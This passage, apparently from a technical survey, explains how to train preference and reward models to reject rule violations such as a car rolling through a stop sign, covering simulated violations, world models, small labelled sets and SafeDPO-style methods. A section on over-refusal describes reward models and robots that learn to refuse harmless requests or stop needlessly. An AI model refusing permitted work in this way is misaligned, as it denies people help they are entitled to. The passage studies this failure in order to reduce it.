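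Each safe-violating pair changes the weight on violations in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the compliant choice. If a violent swerve already scores 5 points below a full stop because it is uncomfortable, 1 − p is 0.0067 and the pair has almost no effect. If a rolling stop scores 1 point above the full stop, 1 − p is 0.73 and the pair changes the weight about 109 times as much. A few comfortable violations can therefore change the weight more than a large collection of swerves.

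Algorithms that search for informative comparisons can produce strange behaviour too. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving question generated to reveal as much as possible about a person's preferences. It offered a choice between a car that repeatedly hit another vehicle and one that left the road and drove backwards. The answer would have revealed preferences about collisions and lane-keeping, but neither option was realistic.

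Their solution was to show only trajectories that some plausible person would want. The method keeps a range of possible preference weights, picks two different sets of weights that are both likely given the answers so far, and computes the best trajectory for each. An engineer could adapt this to stop signs by computing the drive that a passenger who likes smoothness and short waits would prefer if the sign were not there. The result would probably be a comfortable rolling stop.

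Another way to get realistic violations is to run imperfect policies and record their mistakes. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on household tasks in a physics simulator and used a program to check every step against a formal safety rule. Between 6% and 21% of the successful runs broke the rule. These runs are especially useful for training because they still achieved what the user wanted.

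### Learning to recognise the simulator

The easiest mistake to overlook is using real recordings for the compliant examples and simulated ones for the violations. A model can then separate the two by whether a drive looks simulated.

Suppose an engineer pairs real full stops with simulated rolling stops. A linear preference model has one feature that equals 1 for a violation and another that equals 1 for a simulated drive. From safe-safe pairs, it has also learned to value comfort, which gives the rolling stops an advantage of 3 points. In every new pair, the violation feature and the simulation feature differ by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical gradients and stay equal. Suppose that each reaches −2. The first two rows below show how this model ranks the training pairs and real pairs:

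| Training pairs | Pair being ranked | Comfort advantage of rolling stop | Penalty for violation | Penalty for looking simulated | Lead of full stop | Chance given to full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real full stops, simulated rolling stops | Same as in training | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Real full stops, simulated rolling stops | Both real | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both simulated | Both real | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

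If all pairs were like these, the model would reject 100% of violations in test pairs built like the training pairs and 0% on the road. The two weights can also be more unequal. If the simulated look is three times as strong in the model's inputs as the violation, its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so the violation accounts for only a tenth of the total penalty.

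Producing both members of each pair with the same tool fixes this. The simulation feature then never differs within a pair, so training leaves its weight unchanged, just as safe-only training leaves the violation weight unchanged. Training must therefore separate the two members using only the violation weight, which reaches −4 in the example (last row of the table). The stop-sign study avoided the problem because its compliant and violating trajectories were both simulated.

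The two drives should also share as much as possible apart from the violation. *BranchDrive* (2026) offers a convenient format, in which CARLA runs several futures from the same moment. A full stop and a rolling stop made this way would have the same weather, traffic and camera view until the car's behaviour diverged. An engineer who creates violations by editing real recordings should make a harmless edit to the compliant recording too, so that both contain traces of editing.

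Yang and colleagues included both safe and hazardous CARLA clips, which prevents a model from treating every simulated clip as dangerous. But nearly all their real footage was safe, so a model trained on the whole mixture could still learn that real-looking footage is safe. They trained their reward model, which scores videos, on CARLA clips alone. This removes the shortcut, but it is unclear how well the model scores realistic video.

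The same problem can arise with text. The refusals and harmful answers in RM-Bench came from different models, so a reward model that merely preferred one model's style could score well on them. When building training pairs, an engineer could have one model write both the refusal and the harmful answer.

Even when the same tools produce both the safe and the violating simulated examples, a model may not learn to penalise violations in real scenes. A neural network could learn to penalise rolling stops only in scenes that look simulated, because its training data contain no real ones. Testing it on a small set of staged real-world violations, kept out of training, would reveal the problem.

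### World models trained on safe driving

A driving world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually as video, from the current camera view and a planned path. In principle, an engineer could give it a real camera view of an approach to a stop sign and a path that continues without stopping, and get a realistic violation without building a simulator. But the engineer needs the world model because real data contain few violations, and the model was trained on the same kind of data, so it has little basis for predicting what follows an unsafe act.

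*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured this with 100 accident videos. The researchers gave each world model one frame from shortly before the impact, along with the path the car actually took. Given a frame from half a second before the impact, two published models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. Most often, the generated car departed from the specified path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

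The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mixture of routine driving and MM-AU footage, giving extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. This model generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the three models also differ in design and in their other training data. The recorded path may also have helped, because it continues past the impact and a sudden change of speed could reveal the crash.

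A model trained on accident footage might learn only that such footage ends in a crash. To test this, the researchers used 50 crash-free clips from the same collection. Their model generated a collision in 8% of them, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but even 19% is far below 86%, so the model was responding to more than the look of the footage.

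The trials with the dummy tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. At each of 60 moments, a scoring rule compared the predicted results of braking and driving on. In the 30 moments after the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions led to braking every time, while Vista's led to braking only nine times. In the 30 earlier moments, when driving on was correct, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking three times and Vista's never did. All 60 moments come from six trials, so they are not independent, but Vista's errors were more dangerous.

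Yang and colleagues had earlier tried to solve the problem with simulated hazards instead of real accidents. They trained ReSim on four million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips from a labelled driving dataset and the 88,000 CARLA clips. They checked how closely its videos followed a given path on real roads. Adding the CARLA clips reduced the error from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 1.89 for Vista and 0.58 for real video. These figures are for normal driving only. No real video exists for comparison on hazardous paths, so the researchers relied on human judgements for those.

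ReSim and the reward model also chose between two planners' plans in 300 difficult scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. Their choices earned an average driving score of 74.1 out of 100, compared with 69.7 without the CARLA clips and 94.2 for a perfect chooser. Simulated hazards therefore helped with real scenes, but most of the gap to a perfect chooser remained.

World models also require a lot of computation. ReSim took about 14 days to train on 40 high-end graphics processors. Generating four seconds of video takes two minutes on one of them, so 10,000 violations of that length would take about two weeks on a single processor. Its failures include driving through a roadside barrier and losing track of hidden objects.

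Rolling stops may be easier for a world model to simulate than crashes. Safe recordings already show cars moving slowly before the line and, after a full stop, moving slowly across it, so the model only has to combine the two. Predicting how cross traffic would respond is harder, and safe recordings provide little evidence about that.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

Asking people about violations that never happened predates these video models. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which learns a dynamics model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to synthesise trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model trained on these labels can learn about unsafe states without the system ever visiting them.

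ReQueST chooses each trajectory τ to maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model of the environment, and J measures how useful it would be to label. A large λ keeps trajectories realistic, while a small one allows stranger but more informative ones. The method uses four versions of J, which favour trajectories that the reward model is unsure about, scores highly, scores poorly, or has seen nothing like before. High-scoring trajectories can expose violations that the reward model wrongly likes, such as a rolling stop.

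In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. Agents started far from the trap during training, so those that learned only from real movement almost never encountered it. When deployed near the trap, these agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state in the test data as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap.

This result provides little evidence about learned simulators, because the researchers programmed the map's dynamics by hand and ReQueST could get labels for any position. The labels also came from a program that knew the correct answers, not from people. In a car-racing game with a learned dynamics model, ReQueST worked best when its trajectories stayed realistic, and leaving out the low-scoring trajectories reduced its performance most. But that model was trained on random driving, which could include leaving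 the road.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world. An agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge of a platform or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world safely, which produced 15,000 trajectories for training the dynamics model. Contractors then spent ten hours watching 700 generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

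On the platform, this process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed at least 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. The finished agent collected about two of the three apples, while the ordinary one collected all three.

The researchers also removed every trajectory that contained a fall or a touched block, retrained the dynamics model and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This counts against the simplest version of the circularity argument, since a dynamics model trained only on safe behaviour was good enough for training an agent to be safe.

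This may be because contractors had to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The dynamics model therefore only had to show the approach to the edge, which safe exploration includes, and not a fall. Rahtz and colleagues warn that in some tasks no such approach precedes the violation. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

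Picture quality was another limit. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into patches of colour. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when they could not tell what was happening. If a dynamics model becomes too blurry to interpret when it has to depict an unfamiliar violation, contractors following these instructions would label the violation as neutral.

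### Checking for realism

Human ratings are the most direct check, but their value depends on what people are asked. Yang and colleagues asked 15 people 40 questions each about videos of hazardous paths, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path. However, participants were choosing between videos from three models, so the votes don't show whether ReSim's videos resembled real driving. To test that, an engineer could mix real and simulated drives and ask people to identify the real ones. The engineer should also ask separately whether a driver would plausibly behave this way, since a video can look real even when the driving is implausible.

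A classifier can run a similar test on far more examples. The engineer trains it to separate simulated drives from real ones and measures its accuracy on new drives. An accuracy near 50% means that it found no reliable difference, while 95% means that simulated drives clearly differ from real ones in ways a preference model could also use. The test should compare real full stops with simulated full stops, because a classifier that compares real full stops with simulated rolling stops can succeed by detecting the violation. It also needs enough drives, since guessing could plausibly produce 55% accuracy on 100 of them. Even if the classifier can't distinguish simulated full stops from real ones, the simulated rolling stops may still be unrealistic.

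Standard measures of video quality have the same weakness. The Fréchet video distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos, and lower is better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on routine driving, Vista scored 89.4, the best result among the earlier models. Yet Vista generated a collision in only 9% of scenes half a second before a crash.

The most relevant check compares failures in simulation with failures in reality. In *SO-101 Bench*, simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher than real ones, depending on the robot model. Paired simulated and real attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time. In 57 pairs the simulated attempt succeeded and the real one failed, and in 10 the opposite happened. *DREAM* (2026), which tested policies in digital reconstructions of real scenes, showed the opposite bias, with simulated success rates mostly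 7 to 14 points lower than real ones.

Many researchers therefore ask only whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. They often report a correlation, which is 1 if simulated and real results rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Simulated results can be far from real ones even when the correlation is high. For a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), the correlation was 0.88, but one policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 34% of simulated ones. The correlation was also calculated from only three policies, so it could easily be due to chance. A simulator like this may help an engineer choose a policy, but many of the failures it produces would not happen in reality and would make poor training examples.

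Matching success rates do not show that a simulator is realistic, because the simulated robot may fail for different reasons than the real one. *SC3-Eval* (2026) checks whether a learned video simulator reproduces the type of failure, such as misunderstanding the instruction, failing to lift the object or failing to place it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model could match the reference environment's outcomes and still misrepresent how the policies failed.

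The comparison by Peng and colleagues is the most relevant to preference models because they measured rule violations separately from success, both in simulation and on a real robot arm in approximately matched scenes. The simulated and real results agreed only partly, and the researchers describe simulation as a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems. Since a run can succeed and still break the rule, engineers need to check that a simulator predicts violations even if they have already checked that it predicts success.

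Inactivity can distort violation rates. In the simulated tests, robot models without task-specific training appeared 78% to 83% safe, largely because they often did nothing. When they attempted the task, they broke the rule in 30% to 54% of runs. An engineer comparing simulation with reality should therefore count violations only among runs in which the robot attempted the task. To make this comparison for the stop sign, the engineer could stage a few dozen rolling stops on a closed road, recreate each one in the simulator, and compare the speeds, positions and camera images pair by pair.

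## Adding violating pairs to the training data

Suppose the engineer stages a rolling stop, pairs it with a full stop recorded the same way, and marks the full stop as the right answer. Training on this pair changes the violation weight, which safe-only training left at zero. In the earlier comfort example, the weights were 2 for comfort and 0 for violation, the full stop had comfort 0.2, and the rolling stop had comfort 0.7. Subtracting the rejected drive's features from the chosen drive's gives −0.5 for comfort and −1 for violation. With a step size of 1, each training step multiplies these differences by 1 − p and adds the results to the weights, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the full stop.

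| Steps on this pair | Comfort weight | Violation weight | Chance given to full stop | Comfort advantage that cancels the violation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.63 | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.37 | −1.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

After two steps the model ranks the pair correctly, but it still ranks a rolling stop above a full stop if the rolling stop's comfort is higher by more than about 0.91. If comfort ranges from 0 to 1, this happens only when the rolling stop is almost perfectly comfortable and the full stop is among the least comfortable. If comfort ranges from −3 to 3, the model misranks many more pairs. A model that adds up weighted features can therefore score 100% on a test set simply because none of the violations in it is comfortable enough to be ranked first.

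More steps on the same pair would raise the penalty but also lower the comfort weight, because the preferred drive in that pair is the less comfortable one. The comfort weight reaches zero after just under fifty steps and then turns negative, so the model starts to score rough drives higher. Keeping the safe-safe pairs in the training data prevents this. If they hold the comfort weight at 2, the comfort advantage needed to cancel the penalty is about 1.6 after 10 steps on the violating pair, 2.8 after 100 and 4.0 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in steps adds only about 1.2, because each step changes the weights less as the model's confidence about the pair grows.

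### Which violations to add

A model learns far more from a comfortable rolling stop than from a violent swerve. The table compares both with a rolling stop as firm as the full stop. The model is trained on each of the three pairs separately, for two steps starting from weights of 2 and 0. The full stop has comfort 0.2 in every pair.

| Violation in the pair | Comfort of violation | Weights after two steps | Comfort advantage that cancels the penalty |
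|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rolling stop | 0.7 | 1.37 and −1.25 | 0.91 |
| Rolling stop as firm as the full stop | 0.2 | 2.00 and −0.88 | 0.44 |
| Violent swerve through the junction | −2.3 | 2.03 and −0.01 | 0.01 |

Even a hundred steps on the swerve would raise the figure in the last column only to about 0.09. The smooth rolling stop raises the penalty fastest, but the equally firm rolling stop doesn't change the comfort weight, so it is a good choice when the engineer has few safe-safe pairs to protect that weight.

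An experiment with simulated robots supports the same conclusion. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) trained robots on a large set of recordings and a small set of labelled violations. Their method normally uses violations in which the robot performed its task well. When they used violations in which it performed badly instead, none of the methods they tested, including their own, produced safe behaviour in either of the two tasks. Their explanation differs from the one in the table. They argue that a robot can perform badly in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and that a few dozen examples cannot cover them all.

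A violation can also be close to a compliant drive because it barely breaks the rule. Suppose the model has no yes-or-no feature for violations and sees only the car's lowest speed. From rolling stops at 1.5 metres per second, it has learned a weight of −2 per metre per second. Such a stop loses 3 points, which outweighs the 1 point it gains from a comfort advantage of 0.5. A car that creeps over the line at 0.15 metres per second loses only 0.3 points, so it beats the full stop if it has the same comfort advantage. The engineer should therefore include some barely illegal drives. If the inputs record only speed, a linear model would need a weight more negative than −6.7 to reject this one, so adding a feature that jumps at the legal boundary may work better than adding examples.

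### Robots trained with few violations

When the stop-sign study added fifty violating pairs to the training data, the rejection rates of its two baselines rose to 87% and 100%. Several groups have used similar numbers in simulated robot tasks. They trained policies rather than separate preference models, so their results measure how often the robot breaks a rule rather than a rejection rate. The robots earn reward for doing the task and incur cost for breaking a rule, such as exceeding a speed limit or entering a hazardous area. Most of the methods train without access to these rewards and costs.

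Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, gave their method thousands of unlabelled recordings, some safe and some violating, and between 10 and 80 recordings labelled as violations. They treat the unlabelled behaviour as a mixture,

d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N

where d_U, d_P and d_N describe how often each situation and action occurs in the unlabelled, safe and violating behaviour, and α is the unknown share of violating behaviour. Given α, the method can subtract the violating part and imitate the rest. It estimates α from the place where the ratio of d_U to d_N is smallest. Suppose violating robots spend 10% of their time in a spot that safe robots never visit, and the unlabelled data show robots there 3% of the time. All of that 3% must come from violations, so α is 0.3.

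The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule in three of their tasks. The preference-based method trains a Bradley-Terry model to prefer every unlabelled recording to every labelled violation. The last column gives results for a method that has access to the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Labelled violations | Imitating all unlabelled recordings | Preference-based method | SafeDICE | True rewards and costs known |
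|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10 | 22% | 17% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 38% | 35% | 24% | 16% |
| Cartpole | 80 | 48% | 48% | 34% | 6% |

SafeDICE scored at most about half a point lower than imitation on task performance, on a scale of roughly 100. Training on ten violations eliminated measured failures in one task, but in another, a third of the runs still had violations after training on eighty. Jang and colleagues note that some starting positions in Cartpole make a violation unavoidable. But the method with full information failed in only 6% of runs, so most of SafeDICE's failures were avoidable.

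The preference-based method treats all unlabelled recordings as better than the labelled violations, although some unlabelled recordings are violations too. Preference models trained on ordinary recordings have the same weakness. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing groups of recordings. Its model learns a penalty for each action and adds up the penalties in a group of clips from labelled violations and in a group of unlabelled clips. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry formula to give the violating group the higher total. If only one unlabelled recording in ten is safe, a group of eight contains at least one safe recording 57% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 99.9% of the time. The paper uses groups of 128.

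With 50 labelled violations and 200 unlabelled recordings, SafeMIL was much safer than plain imitation on three tasks with speed limits. Its excess cost over a method that knew the true costs was 1.2, 10.2 and 0.9, compared with 14.7, 89.8 and 38.5 for imitation, and it lost little or no reward. The results were worse on navigation tasks. In one, where the robot earns more reward by circling close to a forbidden boundary, the excess cost was 39.2 for SafeMIL and 4.8 for a simpler method that compares individual clips. In another, where the robot presses buttons among hazards, SafeMIL was no safer than imitation. Grouping therefore helps in some tasks, but the simpler method is also worth trying.

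#### The price in task performance

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur et al., 2026) used even fewer violations, with 20 violating recordings and 100 safe ones in each of 12 tasks. It starts with a policy that earns high rewards but breaks the rules. For every situation in a recording, the method samples another action from the current policy. It then uses DPO to train the policy to prefer the recorded action if the recording is safe, or the sampled action if the recording contains a violation. A separate loss term rewards imitation of the safe recordings to keep the robot competent.

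The figures below are averages calculated from the results on the 12 tasks. A policy is over the limit in a task if its average cost exceeds the permitted amount.

| Method | Recordings used for safety | Average reward | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | None | 0.87 | 12 |
| Imitation | 100 safe | 0.57 | 6 |
| Preference training without the imitation term | 100 safe, 20 violating | 0.44 | 5 |
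| SafeDICE | 100 safe, 20 violating | 0.54 | 2 |
| PREFINE | 100 safe, 20 violating | 0.65 | 1 |

Robots trained only to imitate safe recordings still exceeded the safety limit on half of the tasks. Adding twenty violations to the training data helped considerably when the method used them well. The comparison does not isolate their effect, because PREFINE also started from a better policy than imitation did.

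Average reward fell by about a quarter, although Verma and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. The loss varied widely. One walking robot kept its reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from eight times the limit to about an eighth of it. In BallRun, where a ball-shaped robot has to run, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The safe recordings in BallRun had a much lower average reward than the violating ones, which suggests that speed and safety conflict in that task, so some loss was probably unavoidable. A robot under the limit can still break the rule sometimes, because the limit applies to average cost.

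Their comparisons can also be wrong, because an action sampled from the policy is not always worse than a safe recorded action or better than a violating one. For two of the robots, they report contradictory safety labels in about 62% and 38% of comparisons at the last stage they measured. The imitation term makes training less sensitive to these errors. For the CarRun task, they list the same average cost for the safe and the violating recordings. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the robot learned little about safety from the two sets.

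### How many violations are enough

Three of these studies varied the number of labelled violations. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues used 50, 20, 10 and 5 in the task of circling near a boundary. Safety gradually worsened as the number fell, but their method remained safer than the alternatives at every size. Jang and colleagues used the same four numbers in the Walker task. Their preference-based baseline was about as safe as SafeDICE with 50 violations but less safe with fewer. Verma and colleagues found little change when they varied the number for two walking robots.

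One possible reason for the difference is the type of rule. The two walking robots had speed limits, and the same few measurements reveal every violation. In the circling task, the robot can cross the boundary in many places, so examples from one part of the boundary may be of little help in recognising crossings elsewhere. If so, a few dozen examples of a rolling stop may be enough for a model that receives the car's speed and position directly. A model that receives only camera images probably needs many more, because it has to recognise the stop line in different weather, light and traffic.

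The number of violations needed therefore depends on the project. The engineer can estimate it by training the model with 5, 10, 20 and 50 violations and measuring how often it rejects violations kept out of training. If the rejection rate is still rising at 50, more examples should help. If it has levelled off well below 100%, the next examples should probably differ in kind from those already added. Each size needs several random selections, because a single set of five violations may happen to be unusually informative.

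Label errors reduce the benefit of adding violating pairs. In the circling task, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% and 50% of the violating examples with ordinary recordings, and safety declined as the share grew. Their method was still safer than the alternatives with 20% wrong labels, so an engineer need not discard a set of violating examples because a few are mislabeled.

### Rejecting kinds of violation missing from training

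Training on a few violations may not teach a model to reject other kinds. Suppose the linear model has one feature for rolling through a stop sign and another for crossing a solid line. If the new pairs contain rolling stops but no solid-line crossings, the solid-line feature is zero in both drives of every pair. Training therefore leaves its weight unchanged, just as safe-only training left the violation weight unchanged. If the model instead has a single feature that equals 1 for any traffic violation, training on rolling stops also teaches it to penalise solid-line crossings. But computing that feature requires a program that already recognises both violations.

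Adding pairs with one kind of violation can make the model worse at rejecting another. Suppose a model has learned a weight of −0.3 per second of waiting, and the engineer trains it on pairs in which a three-second full stop beats a rolling stop with no wait, with the two drives otherwise equal. Two training steps with a step size of 0.1 raise the weight to about +0.08, so the model now rewards waiting when it should penalise the failure to stop. Now suppose another car stops with its nose in the pedestrian crossing and waits there for six seconds. The model's predicted chance that a proper three-second stop beats this one falls from 71% before the new training to 44% afterwards.

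Pairs in which both drives wait equally long would reduce this error, and adding examples of cars that stop in the crossing would correct it directly. The engineer should therefore divide the violations into kinds, such as rolling through, stopping past the line and failing to give way, and include several examples of each. To test whether the model can reject a kind it has never seen, the engineer can leave one kind out of training, measure the rejection rate on it, and repeat this for each kind.

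Training on violations from one source can sometimes help a preference model reject violations from another. Bai and colleagues' preference models, for example, gave lower scores to harmful replies from an outside dataset. But their training data included thousands of adversarial conversations, which cover a much wider range of violations than fifty examples of drivers rolling through stop signs. Burnwal and colleagues warn in *OSIL* that a robot may fail to avoid important kinds of bad behaviour if its examples don't include them.

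### The share and weight of violating pairs

In a linear model without a penalty on large weights, safe-safe pairs never change the violation weight, because their violation difference is zero. A small share of violating pairs therefore slows learning but does not stop it. But the share matters a great deal when engineers penalise large weights, as many do.

Suppose the safe-safe pairs hold the comfort weight at 2, and every violating pair has a rolling stop that is more comfortable by 0.5. Training minimises the average loss plus 0.005v², where v is the size of the penalty for a violation. The best value of v satisfies

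s × 1 / (1 + exp(v − 1)) = 0.01v

where s is the share of violating pairs in the training data. If half the pairs contain a violation, v is about 3.6, and the model gives the full stop a 93% chance of winning. If the engineer adds 50 violating pairs to 100,000 safe-safe pairs, s is 0.0005 and v is only 0.04. The full stop then has a 28% chance, barely more than before.

Counting each of the fifty violating pairs 2,000 times would restore the original balance and, in this linear model, the full effect. But the copies add no information about other junctions, cars or speeds. A large neural network can memorise the fifty pairs, and may then reject those rolling stops without rejecting new ones.

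Too much weight on safety also hurts task performance. Verma and colleagues found that a walking robot earned more reward but committed more violations when the imitation term had a high weight than when it had a low one. The best weight depends on how bad a violation is compared with poor task performance, which can't be determined from the training data.

### Over-refusal and unnecessary stops

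A language model that learns to reject harmful answers may also learn to reject harmless ones, a problem known as over-refusal. The cause resembles the simulator problem in the previous section. Suppose a reward model has one feature that equals 1 if a response refuses and another that equals 1 if it gives harmful help. The model also gives any answer 1 point more than a refusal for being helpful. In every added pair, a refusal beats a harmful answer, so both features differ by 1 between the two responses. Training therefore raises the weight on refusal and lowers the weight on harmful help by equal amounts, say to 2 and −2.

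| Weights for refusing and for harmful help | Chance given to refusing a harmful request | Chance given to answering a harmless request that sounds alarming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0 and −4 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The first model rejects harmful help but also refuses to explain how to kill an enemy in a video game. To get the second model, the engineer has to add pairs in which the preferred response answers a harmless request that sounds alarming and the rejected response refuses it. These pairs lower the weight on refusing, so the harmful pairs then have to increase the penalty for harmful help. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models show how severe over-refusal can become without the right balance of data.

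If stopping is preferred to driving on in every added pair, a driving model may learn to score stopping higher everywhere, including at green lights. The engineer should also add pairs from junctions without a stop sign, in which driving through at a legal speed is preferred to a needless stop. In the final test, the engineer should report the rate of needless stops alongside the rejection rate.

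Training on violations can also make a system worse at its task without making it refuse. When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the robot committed fewer violations but became overly cautious, and its reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for text. Its method pairs a safer model's answers with the original model's answers and trains on the difference. DPO alone made the outputs safer but less well written. Imitating the safer answers kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, and combining the two made the outputs both safe and fluent. In both cases, imitating good examples preserved abilities that weakened when the system learned what to avoid from comparisons alone.

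### Whether to use a separate safety score

To keep comfort from outweighing a violation, an engineer can train two models. One scores how much people like a behaviour, and the other, called a cost model, scores how badly it breaks the rule. The system then picks the most liked behaviour among those the cost model accepts. In the comfort example, the first model gives the full stop 0.4 and the rolling stop 1.4. If the cost model rejects the rolling stop, the car makes the full stop, even if the first model gives the rolling stop 100.

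Using separate models also keeps rule labels from distorting the data on people's tastes. If a passenger picks the rolling stop and the engineer marks the full stop as correct, a single model trained on the engineer's label learns partly that the passenger dislikes comfort. With two models, the passenger's choice can train the preference model, while the engineer's label, based on the traffic code, trains the cost model.

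Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, describe how an existing method for language models, Safe RLHF, follows this approach. It trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on judgements of which is less harmful plus a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer. It then looks for a policy with the highest reward, while staying close to the original model, subject to

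c(x, y) ≤ 0

for every answer y that the policy may give to a prompt x, where c is the cost. If the cost model gives a rolling stop a cost of −0.1 by mistake, the constraint permits it. The separation removes the trade-off between comfort and legality but not errors in recognising violations.

How well a learned cost model works depends on the task. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues compared robots trained with their learned cost model to robots trained with the true costs. The results were nearly identical in the three speed-limit tasks. The true costs worked better in the circling task, and in two other navigation tasks the learned costs produced safe robots that earned less reward.

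Many systems add the two scores together when they train the policy, which brings back the trade-off. *OSIL* adds the predicted cost, multiplied by a coefficient, to the imitation loss. The coefficient rises when the policy's actions have higher predicted costs than the recorded actions, which makes the trade-off stricter but does not rule out violations.

#### Safety shared by people with different goals

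Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, show how difficult it can be to choose such a coefficient. They consider people who want a robot to go to different places but all want it to avoid the same dangerous area. Their comparisons therefore contain information about safety even if nobody labels a violation. The obvious way to use it is to train one preference model on everyone's comparisons and combine its score with the reward for a new task:

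r = (1 − ω) r_task + ω r_pref

Suppose the robot weights the preference score by ω and the task reward by 1 − ω. If a shortcut through the dangerous area earns 1 extra point of task reward but loses 3 points of preference score, the robot avoids it only if ω is above 0.25. Suppose also that the new task is to go to place C, but most of the people in the data wanted the robot to go to place A. If C earns 1 extra point of task reward and A earns 2 extra points of preference score, the robot goes to C only if ω is below 0.33. If A earns 4 extra points instead, ω must be below 0.2, so no value of ω makes the robot both avoid the shortcut and go to C.

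Lin and Brown avoid the sum by learning a set of skills from the comparisons, each reflecting what some group of people prefers. Since everyone avoids the dangerous area, the skills should avoid it too. A second policy then chooses among the skills to complete the new task, with a penalty for choosing skills unlike those in the data. Across six simulated tasks, the safety cost was about 97% lower than for a robot trained on task reward alone, and the reward was comparable to that of methods with explicit safety information. The results were similar when some goals were much more common than others in the data.

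This approach still needs comparisons that include unsafe behaviour, and it relies on people agreeing about safety. Passengers probably agree about collisions, but if many of them like rolling stops, a skill learned from their choices may include rolling stops.

#### Training a language model without a cost model

Kim and colleagues propose SafeDPO, a simpler method that needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It starts with ordinary preference data and a safe or unsafe label for each answer, in the format that *Suan* (2026) sets out. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO swaps the answers in any pair where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so that the safe answer is always the preferred one. It then trains the language model with DPO. Pairs of two safe answers keep their original order, so the model still learns from them what people like.

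SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so training keeps pushing the two apart even after the safe one scores higher. In the comfort example, subtracting a margin of 2 from the full stop's lead when calculating 1 − p makes each step larger. After two steps the weights are 1.09 and −1.81 instead of 1.37 and −1.25, and a rolling stop needs a comfort advantage of 1.66 instead of 0.91 to win. The margin also lowers the comfort weight further, and safe-safe pairs would have to restore it.

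Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the ideal solution, which never gives an unsafe answer. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the goal SafeDPO sets out to optimise. Both can be right, since training stops long before a real model reaches the ideal solution, and the margin affects where the model ends up.

Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO is competitive with more complicated methods on both safety and human preferences. It also takes less computation, because it trains one model instead of three and generates no new answers during training. But swapping answers does not help with pairs of two refusals, and Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs with DPO can weaken a model's refusals. An engineer who uses SafeDPO should therefore check how many pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

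## Measuring how reliable the rejection is

After training on violating pairs, a model may make no mistakes on its test, just as the SVM of Karagulle and colleagues made none on fifty pairs. Let π be the model's true failure rate, the chance that it ranks the violation higher in a random safe-violating pair. If the n test pairs are independent, the model ranks them all correctly with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. A model that fails 10% of the time would get a perfect score on fifty pairs only 0.5% of the time, so a perfect score makes that rate implausible. But a model that fails 3% of the time would get one 22% of the time, so the test can't rule out that rate.

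Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact limit for this situation. They find the failure rate at which a perfect score has only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For fifty pairs this gives 5.8%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Carter and Woolson, writing about side effects in medical trials, warn against calling a treatment harmless just because no patient in a small group was harmed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a common shortcut, the "rule of 3", which puts the limit at 3/n, or 6% for fifty pairs.

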